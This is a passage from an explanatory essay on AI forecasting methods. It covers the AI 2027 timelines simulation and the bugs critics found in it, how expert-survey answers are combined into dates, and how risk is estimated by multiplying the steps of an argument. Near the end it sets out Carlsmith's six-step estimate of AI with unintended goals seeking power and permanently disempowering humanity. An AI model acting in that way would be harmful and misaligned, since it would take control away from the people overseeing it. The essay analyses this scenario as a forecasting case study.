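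Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from a guess at when AI will reach a very high score on METR's RE-Bench tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real research, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The simulation draws these times with a correlation of 0.7, because an AI that is slow to acquire one skill is probably slow to acquire others. If the draws were independent, short times would more often offset long ones, and the range of arrival dates would be too narrow. Lifland's median was December 2028. Forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got 2032.

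### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, objected first to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months of progress, whatever its starting value, and so passes any required horizon by then. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would arrive before the end of 2029.

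A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The median can move because the exponential runs depend on the starting horizon. At Lifland's medians, the change adds 161 months of progress to an exponential run and 8 to a superexponential one. Even raising the starting horizon nearly a millionfold, from 15 milliseconds to four hours, shortens a superexponential run by only 11 months.

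titotal also found it strange that the 10% had no uncertainty attached, since it was one of the most influential parameters in the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered several reasons for acceleration, but none of them pointed to this particular curve. One reason was that companies had been releasing their AI models sooner after training them. If so, the true growth was slower than release dates suggest, so the argument pointed the wrong way. The forecasters withdrew it.

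The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defended the curve itself in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published late in 2025. The group argues that the nanosecond test should not change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a given doubling time applies only at a particular horizon. An AI with a much lower horizon would still have to go through the earlier, slower doublings, so the whole curve should move to the right. With that adjustment, starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 160 years to the forecast.

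This answers the test well, and it also shows a danger in changing one input at a time. Two parameters that look separate in the code can depend on each other, and changing only one then produces a scenario that nobody believes. But the answer doesn't establish that each doubling is 10% easier than the last.

The AI Futures Project's main arguments are that very long tasks need few extra skills and that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The reply tests the idea of an infinite horizon by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. Suppose an ordinary coder completes a task with probability p, and a fast coder can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success. The fast coder then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which exceeds 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%.

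Assuming that attempts are independent is generous, because someone who lacks an idea the task requires will probably lack it every time. The argument also doesn't establish when acceleration would become noticeable. Lifland's intuition is that this happens at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated how hard different doublings would be without looking at what his estimates would imply for the curve. They corresponded to each doubling taking about 7% less effort than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. He said the constant 10% was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. The forecasters kept the simple curve because they found no better one that was equally simple. They also said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

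### Errors in the code

The most consequential mistake was in step six. With x as the fraction of the way to the superhuman coder, the code and the intended formula were

as coded: m = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

as intended: m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway, the coded formula gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87, so the simulation had AI speeding up research far too early. In the two median runs above, the intended formula lengthens the wait from 40 to 50 months under exponential growth and from 21 to 27 months under superexponential growth.

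titotal exposed the problem by running the simulation backwards. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing research down, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. titotal blamed an unjustified equation. According to the AI Futures Project, it was a bug that a look at the past would have revealed before publication. Fixing it moved the median nine months later.

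Lifland had already revised the simulation in May 2025, prompted by another reader, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list each change's effect on the median of the horizon method.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Model diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
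| Add uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later |
| Raise software's share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| Update the schedules for computing power and staff growth | none |

Each effect is estimated from 5,000 runs and could be off by a month or two, so the effects don't add up exactly to the overall shift of 18 months. Adding the nine months from the bug gives the full move from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

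Hardly any of this came from new measurements of AI. The largest change came from a new equation for diminishing returns, and the change to software's share came from a revised judgement. The new median is still well inside the original 80% range, so a plan that covered the whole range would have needed little change, but one built around the original median would have used a date that was 27 months too early by the forecasters' later estimate.

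### Differences between the text and the code

For the second method, the write-up shows an S-curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal did not find the curve in the simulation code. The forecasters had instead entered their own ranges for the date when AI would reach the target score of 1.5. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the fitted curve gave roughly early 2026 to early 2027.

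titotal first called this a falsehood and said that the write-up left the parameter out. It was in a table, and titotal apologised, but maintained that a reader would assume the curve fed into the simulation. The AI Futures Project replied that two forecasters could not have had different dates if the curve had supplied them, and that the text gave a reason for adjusting the curve. It accepted that this wasn't fully clear and added a sentence to the write-up.

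The curve would have been a weak basis for a forecast anyway. The forecasters assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, and reported that moving this ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year. But titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was above the target. With a ceiling below the target, such as 1.4, AI would never reach it. Testing only values that favour the conclusion can make a decisive assumption seem unimportant. The AI Futures Project has since dropped RE-Bench from its forecasts.

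A well-known graph on the AI 2027 website did not come from the simulation, although people took it for the simulation's output. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the simulation used 10%. After further checks, the forecasters found that a bug had also made the plotted curve differ from the one described in the caption. They apologised and noted that the simulation's central path was lower in 2025 than the plotted curve. Plotting the real output would therefore have made new results look like stronger evidence for early dates.

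### Whether to publish an imperfect forecast

titotal thinks that people should not base life decisions on a forecasting model with neither a strong theory nor a record of matching data, and declined to offer an alternative because it would be just as shaky. The better course is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but thinks it is hard to apply without probabilities. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, has to assume something about when AI will transform work. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that the change is far off. The forecasters consider intuition combined with a flawed simulation better than intuition alone. Readers can also see how a published simulation produced its date, check its intermediate predictions, and correct it.

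The forecasters had offered to pay for useful criticism, and they gave titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding problems that the forecasters had missed. These findings make a strong case for publishing the code. titotal's complaint about presentation is also fair, because the write-up did not explicitly warn that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement until the forecasters added a warning in December 2025. Lifland's own forecast, which allowed for factors outside the simulation, had a median of 2030 from the start.

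### The successor and its most sensitive parameter

At the end of 2025 the group released a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the arrival of the automated coder, AI good enough at software engineering that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Growth in AI capabilities now depends on effective compute, the amount of computing power needed to match an AI model's performance using the training methods of a fixed reference date. Simulated progress can therefore slow down when investment slows and speed up when AI helps with research.

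The 10% is now an adjustable parameter, d, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before, so values below 1 mean superexponential growth. One of METR's researchers pointed out that changing d can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, has so much influence. The horizon must double about 13 times to grow from 45 minutes to three years of work. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and progress is otherwise steady, all 13 take 3.4 years at d = 0.9, 6 years at d = 1 and 11 years at d = 1.1. These values are hard to tell apart using recent data. Lifland's median for d is 0.92. In reply to METR's researcher, one of the forecasters said that setting d to exactly 1 under his own settings gave an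 arrival date of 2035, but that this date also depended on other subjective choices, especially the required horizon.

### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, moved the median dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of METR's revised task set and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo alone cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

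The update doesn't divide the shift among these causes, but the exponential formula gives a rough estimate. Over 13 doublings, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the arrival date forward by about 20 months. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which brings it forward by about 6 months. Acceleration would make both figures smaller. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount without the cut in the required horizon, so the doubling time was probably the main cause.

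Estimates of the doubling time depend on judgement as well as data. Both forecasters had the same measurements, and the AI Futures Project attributes the half-month difference between their doubling times to Lifland giving more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend. Over 13 doublings, that difference adds up to about six months. They also disagree about how reliable an automated coder has to be, and about how to measure the length of a task that many people do in parallel.

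By August 2026 the forecasters had found a way to depend less on time horizons. They had come to see it as a serious weakness that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project now also extrapolates revenue and, as its preferred measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1:

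wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The table changes one of these at a time, using other values from the update.

| Change | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
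| Uplift now is 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 months |

The required level hardly matters here, unlike with time horizons. Most of the uncertainty is about the present level, which researchers can measure, but the existing measurements are poor. The value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The value of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study, which METR believes was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

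The doubling time has a similar problem. Uplift was 1.25 in one survey at Anthropic and 4 in another seven months later, which implies doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from comparing different things. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the newer AI model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues.

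All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a fairly weak reason, because the methods share the same assumptions about future computing power and research, and the same people chose the parameters. The update acknowledges that the people choosing them may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift calculation's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

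The medians became only slightly earlier in August, but that shift combined several changes. The forecasters removed an approximation that had become inaccurate and would have made the predicted arrival of automated coders too early. They also decided that their dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down needs to allow for that separately. Because of these changes, the difference between an older date and the new one doesn't only reflect new information about AI.

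The forecasters still adjust the simulation's results by hand. Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before because the new simulation is better tested. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the simulation's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

### Errors in borrowed inputs

Mistakes in the research that supplies a simulation's parameters, or in how that research is used, also affect the simulation's results. Lifland relied partly on Epoch AI's estimates of falling AI prices to estimate the delay before a superhuman coder becomes fast and cheap enough. His median for the full delay, before allowing for AI already being cheaper than people, was 6.9 months. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that he had combined speed and cost incorrectly. The corrected reasoning gives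 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data and 0.7 years from RE-Bench.

Another common input is a scaling law, which describes how a language model's error falls as developers use more computing power and data. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses one to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI whose writing is indistinguishable from a person's. The law's parameters came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed some of that study's data from a published chart and refitted the law. They got different parameters and found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow for the number of experiments.

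Small differences in such parameters matter because the forecast extends the law so far. If the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −γ, reducing it to a tenth takes 10^(1/γ) times as much computing power. That is about 4.6 million times as much if γ is 0.15, and 360,000 times as much if γ is 0.18. These requirements differ by a factor of 13, even though both curves could pass close to the same experimental results.

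An important input to simulations in which AI speeds up AI research is whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If they can, millions of automated researchers could greatly accelerate progress. If labour and computing power are complements, most of those researchers would be waiting for computing time. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this with data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power are substitutes in its baseline specification, but complements when the estimate accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models.

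Four companies are too few to settle the matter. A forecaster who draws values only from one specification's confidence interval will never sample the other possibility, however many simulations they run. Giving each specification some probability and sampling across them, as Lifland did with the shapes of growth, at least includes the disagreement in the result.

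## Combining expert forecasts

A forecaster can ask experts when they expect a capability to arrive, instead of extending a trend or running a simulation. Different ways of combining their answers into one date give results decades apart. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI illustrates this well because its raw answers are public and a second analyst has reanalysed them with different choices. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied.

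### From three answers to a date

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report asking in two ways when AI will outperform people at everything. One version was about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when machines could do the same for every occupation.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the number of years until each. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues then took these steps:

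1. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three pairs. This gives every respondent a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about.
2. For each year, take the arithmetic mean of the respondents' probabilities.
3. Find the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The result was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which varied the choices in turn. It also gives the median answers before any fitting or averaging.

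| What respondents received | Median answer, all tasks | Median answer, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% probability | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% probability | 50 years | 100 years |
| 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| 50 years | not asked | 10% |

### All tasks or all occupations

In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents put full automation of occupations more than 60 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

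Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time it takes to deploy AI across the economy. This explanation is doubtful because both versions of the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have ignored it, but the survey had no question about deployment.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause either, but point to two other differences between the versions. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the version about occupations first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

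Adamczewski treats the two versions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each version equal weight. He argues that people will remember a single headline whatever the analyst does, and that publishing two dates lets readers choose the one they like. He also notes that Grace and colleagues already pool answers to differently worded questions, because their 2047 estimate combines answers from respondents who were given years with answers from respondents who were given probabilities.

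He has only moderate confidence in the choice to pool the answers. Pooling is sensible for someone who needs one number and has no reason to prefer either wording. But the pooled date lies between two groups of answers and describes neither well, so anyone who uses it should also know the separate date for each wording.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The table of raw answers shows another effect of wording. When respondents were given probabilities and asked for the number of years, the median answer put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 20 years away. When they were given periods and asked for probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts assigned people to the two formats at random, so a difference this large is very unlikely to come from chance differences between the groups.

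After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years (roughly 2040) from respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years (roughly 2057) from those who were given years and asked for probabilities. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and also for single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median answer among respondents given years was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those given probabilities expected the chance to reach 50% by then or earlier.

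One possible reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance presupposes that such a year exists. A respondent who doubts it can only name a very distant year, whereas someone given a period can answer 0%. If that is right, giving people periods is the more neutral format. It also suits risk planning, where the usual question is how likely something is within five or ten years. But the choice of periods may influence the answers too, and nobody knows which format better captures what the experts believe.

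### Fitting a curve to three points

A gamma distribution can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the first step of the method changes what many respondents said. How it changes their answers depends on the loss function, the measure of error that the fitting procedure minimises. Grace and colleagues used the squared difference between the stated and the fitted probability:

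squared error = Σ (p − q)²

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the fitted one. This treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although the difference between 94% and 99% is a much bigger difference in belief than the one between 50% and 55%. Adamczewski found that when the curve could not match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third badly. The badly missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one in his examples. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it above 99.9%, which multiplies the odds by 777.

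Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The penalty here becomes very large as q approaches 0 or 1 while p does not, so the procedure avoids turning "very likely" into "certain". He also tried other families of curves, including a proprietary one that always passes through all three points.

None of this made much difference to the combined forecast, even though more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor. Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why, but thinks it may be because most of the fits were acceptable. A forecaster who only needs the combined date therefore does not need to worry about this choice. It matters more for quoting individual experts or studying the most and least worried ones, because the distortion is worst at the ends of their curves.

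### Averaging the probabilities

The second step, combining the individual curves, has more influence. Suppose two experts put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first expert lowers the estimate to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds reacts much more strongly. It converts each probability p to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts:

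combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n), where odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is 0.0335, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the same method gives 1.0%.

This rule is attractive if the expert who says 0.1% has good evidence for such a low number. If experts who give extreme answers are mostly overconfident, it gives the most influence to the least reliable experts. The arithmetic mean suits a forecaster who thinks one of the experts is right but cannot tell which, because it equals the probability of the event if each expert is equally likely to be right.

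The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers 0%. The odds for that answer are zero, which makes the whole product zero and overrides every other answer. An answer of 100% has the opposite effect, and if the data contain both, the result is undefined. Many respondents to the survey did answer 0% or 100%. The curves fitted to other respondents' answers often come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. This rounding happens sooner near 1 than near 0, because computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1.

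Clipping, which statisticians call winsorising, removes the zeros by replacing every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself, but the limit then largely determines the result. If three experts answer 0%, 1% and 10%, for example, the combined forecast depends largely on the number that replaces the 0%.

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% |
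| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

The arithmetic mean of the same three answers is 3.7%. In general, if a share f of the experts answer zero, lowering the clipping limit tenfold divides the combined odds by 10^f. Adamczewski considers clipping too subjective for a headline result, but he used it to show what the arithmetic mean implies. For both tasks and occupations, the arithmetic mean gives about the same result as the geometric mean with all answers clipped to between 10% and 90%. Those limits are severe for a survey that asked half its respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

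An analyst can also average the years by which experts think an event will reach a given probability. The arithmetic mean is useless for this because an answer can be arbitrarily far in the future. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the mean of the raw answers is about 784,000 years.

The median avoids that problem and gives the same curve whether it is taken across probabilities or across years. An expert's probability for 2050 is above 30% if and only if it reaches 30% before 2050. So if the median probability for 2050 is 30%, the median year for a 30% chance is 2050. Adamczewski chose the median only for this convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

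The mean and median differ most at the near and far ends of the forecast. Among respondents who were given time periods, the mean probability of automating all occupations within 20 years was 12.3%, and the median was 2%. Most people gave very low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones, which raised the mean without changing the median. A majority considered full automation by 2500 nearly certain, and the lower estimates from the rest pulled the mean well below the median.

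The arithmetic mean seems a safer default than the median for the early dates that matter most in a risk forecast. The median can be close to zero even when a sizeable minority of experts consider the event likely, and planners would want to know about that minority. Careless high answers also raise the mean, so forecasters should check the median too. The choice of average also matters, in a different way, when a forecaster multiplies experts' probabilities along the steps of a risk argument.

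### Adamczewski's combined estimate

Adamczewski's preferred analysis pools tasks and occupations, uses his flexible curves and takes the median. The table sets it beside the original method.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

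These are the numbers in Adamczewski's reanalysis, where the median for occupations is 2110 instead of the published 2116.

The combined estimate changes several choices at once, but nearly all of the 26-year move in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073, must come from adding the answers about occupations. When Adamczewski used his curves and the median for each question separately, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones.

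Using the median instead of the mean mostly affects the outer dates. The original method puts 792 years between a 20% and an 80% chance of automating all occupations, because the mean cannot reach 80% until many of the sceptics' curves have risen. In the combined estimate, the gap is 55 years. The median is unaffected by how far away the most sceptical dates are, so the shorter gap does not mean that the experts agree more than the original results suggested.

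### The average is precise but the experts disagree

The 95% confidence interval around Grace and colleagues' average curve is narrow, and narrower than in 2022, but they warn that this only reflects a larger sample. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so it shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much.

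The survey asked researchers to estimate the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general version of this question, with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The standard error is therefore 23 ÷ √1,321, or 0.63 points, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 15% to 17.4%. The individual answers varied much more, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

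Adamczewski shows the middle half of the experts' forecasts instead of the confidence interval. These forecasts range from 1% to 60% for automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048. The middle 95% would have covered almost his entire chart. Part of this spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded, rather than from disagreement in the usual sense. If people's answers depend so much on the wording, many of them may not have a settled opinion.

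A narrow spread of forecasts would not be strong evidence that they are accurate either. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. They were probably repeating what people had already published, so adding their answers to an expert panel's forecasts would count the same opinions twice.

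### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published the latest round of the survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, well over a year before publishing them. The forecast date for a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098.

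Whether these shifts are real depends partly on whether AI Impacts processed both rounds the same way. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future surveys. That code can reproduce either the original method or his own, and Portfolio does not report which settings AI Impacts used. The new results still list tasks and occupations separately, so AI Impacts did not adopt his pooled headline figure, which could not be meaningfully compared with the old forecast of 2047.

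A switch from the mean to the median is unlikely to explain the shift. In the 2023 data, using one instead of the other hardly moved the 50% date for either question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methodology explains that the questions have also stayed almost identical from year to year. Both dates moved earlier, which is further evidence of a real change. The 50% date was also 24 years away in the 2023 survey and only 18 years away in the 2024 survey, a larger drop than the time between the surveys would account for.

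The size of the shift is less certain. The five-year shift is small compared with the 17-year gap between the two answer formats, so a modest change in how people responded to one format could account for much of it. The sample also changed. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

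Grace and colleagues checked the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 in two ways. The change was statistically significant when they tested only respondents who had received probabilities, and even the format that produced longer waits gave a shorter wait in 2023 than both formats combined had given in 2022. The shift to 2042 would have to pass the same tests, with the same code applied to both sets of answers, before a forecaster could rely on its size. The 20% and 80% dates need these tests even more, because they depend heavily on the choice between mean and median.

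The apparent change in answers to the extinction question can depend heavily on the summary statistic. Between the two surveys, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents prefer round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until enough people move to 10%, and then jumps. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only narrowly reached 10%. In 2023 the three versions had already produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The mean is a better guide to the change here, and it indicates a modest increase in concern.

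### A later date with a condition attached

The most recent of these surveys gives a later date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the one from 2024. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, is 2047.

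These dates have a condition attached. The panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. To get the overall chance of the event by a certain year, one has to multiply the two:

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. The date is approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the experts' own products. Still, leaving out the condition makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

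The dates in the AI Impacts survey are also conditional, in this case on science continuing without major disruption. Nobody has estimated how likely respondents think that is, so their unconditional dates are unknown.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required AI to be cheaper than a person. AI Impacts' definition is stricter on these points, so the definitions alone don't explain why the institute's date is later. Requiring a commercial product and agreement from a majority of the panel probably makes the institute's date somewhat later.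 The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, whereas AI Impacts surveyed people who publish AI research.

The choice of experts can move the date further. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took part in its forecasting survey the year before gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, roughly, as junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The AI Futures Project combined their answers by taking the median of their individual medians. This ignores how uncertain each person was, so two groups with the same medians would get the same date even if one was nearly sure and the other was mostly guessing.

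The 20-year gap between that group and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts comes partly from different definitions, but most of it probably reflects disagreement between the people each survey reached. Averaging within either group cannot resolve that disagreement, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each group, for instance by comparing the accuracy of their earlier forecasts.

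## From capability to expected harm

Forecasters who correctly predict when a dangerous capability will arrive must still estimate how much harm would follow. Because the most serious outcomes have never happened, they cannot calculate the frequency of those outcomes from records and have to turn human judgements into numbers. One way is to split the path to harm into steps, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. Another is to have experts label a small set of examples, such as jobs that machines can or cannot do, and train a classifier to label the rest.

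### Multiplying the steps of an argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI with unintended goals permanently takes power from humanity by 2070. It splits the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
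| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
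| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities this way doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But errors compound, so overestimating all six probabilities by a fifth makes the result about three times too high. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%.

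When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The arrival date affects the overall estimate through the first step. A forecaster who is now 95% sure that such AI will be possible by 2070, and who accepts the other five numbers, gets an overall estimate of 7.5%.

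Carlsmith warns of two biases that could make the product too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities, which would lower the product with every step added. For example, someone who never goes above 95% would cut any estimate by 40% by adding ten near-certain steps. The product is also a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps happening, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

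As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because he knew the earlier answer and tried to keep his estimates consistent.

Connections between steps also matter in calculations that count layers of protection. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail, the probability of catastrophe is higher than it first seems because the layers are related. If four independent layers each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. If each failure raises the next layer's chance of failing to 80%, the chance that all four fail is 25.6%.

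### Two experts, three answers

A forecaster who consults several experts also has to decide whether to average their answers before or after multiplying the steps together. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.9 to each of six steps and another gives 0.3. Multiplying each expert's six probabilities gives 53.1% for the first and 0.07% for the second.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
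| Average each step, then multiply | 0.6^6 | 4.7% |
| Multiply each expert's steps, then take the arithmetic mean | (53.1% + 0.07%) ÷ 2 | 26.6% |
| Multiply each expert's steps, then take the geometric mean of odds | √(1.134 × 0.00073) = 0.0288, as odds | 2.8% |

The experts and their opinions are the same in every row, yet the highest result is more than nine times the lowest.

Averaging the experts' estimates at each step is like tossing a new coin each time to decide which expert is right. That would make sense if they disagreed for unrelated reasons at each step. But one expert is more worried at every step, which suggests a general difference in how they see AI. In that case, a single coin toss should decide who is right about the whole argument, which gives 26.6%.

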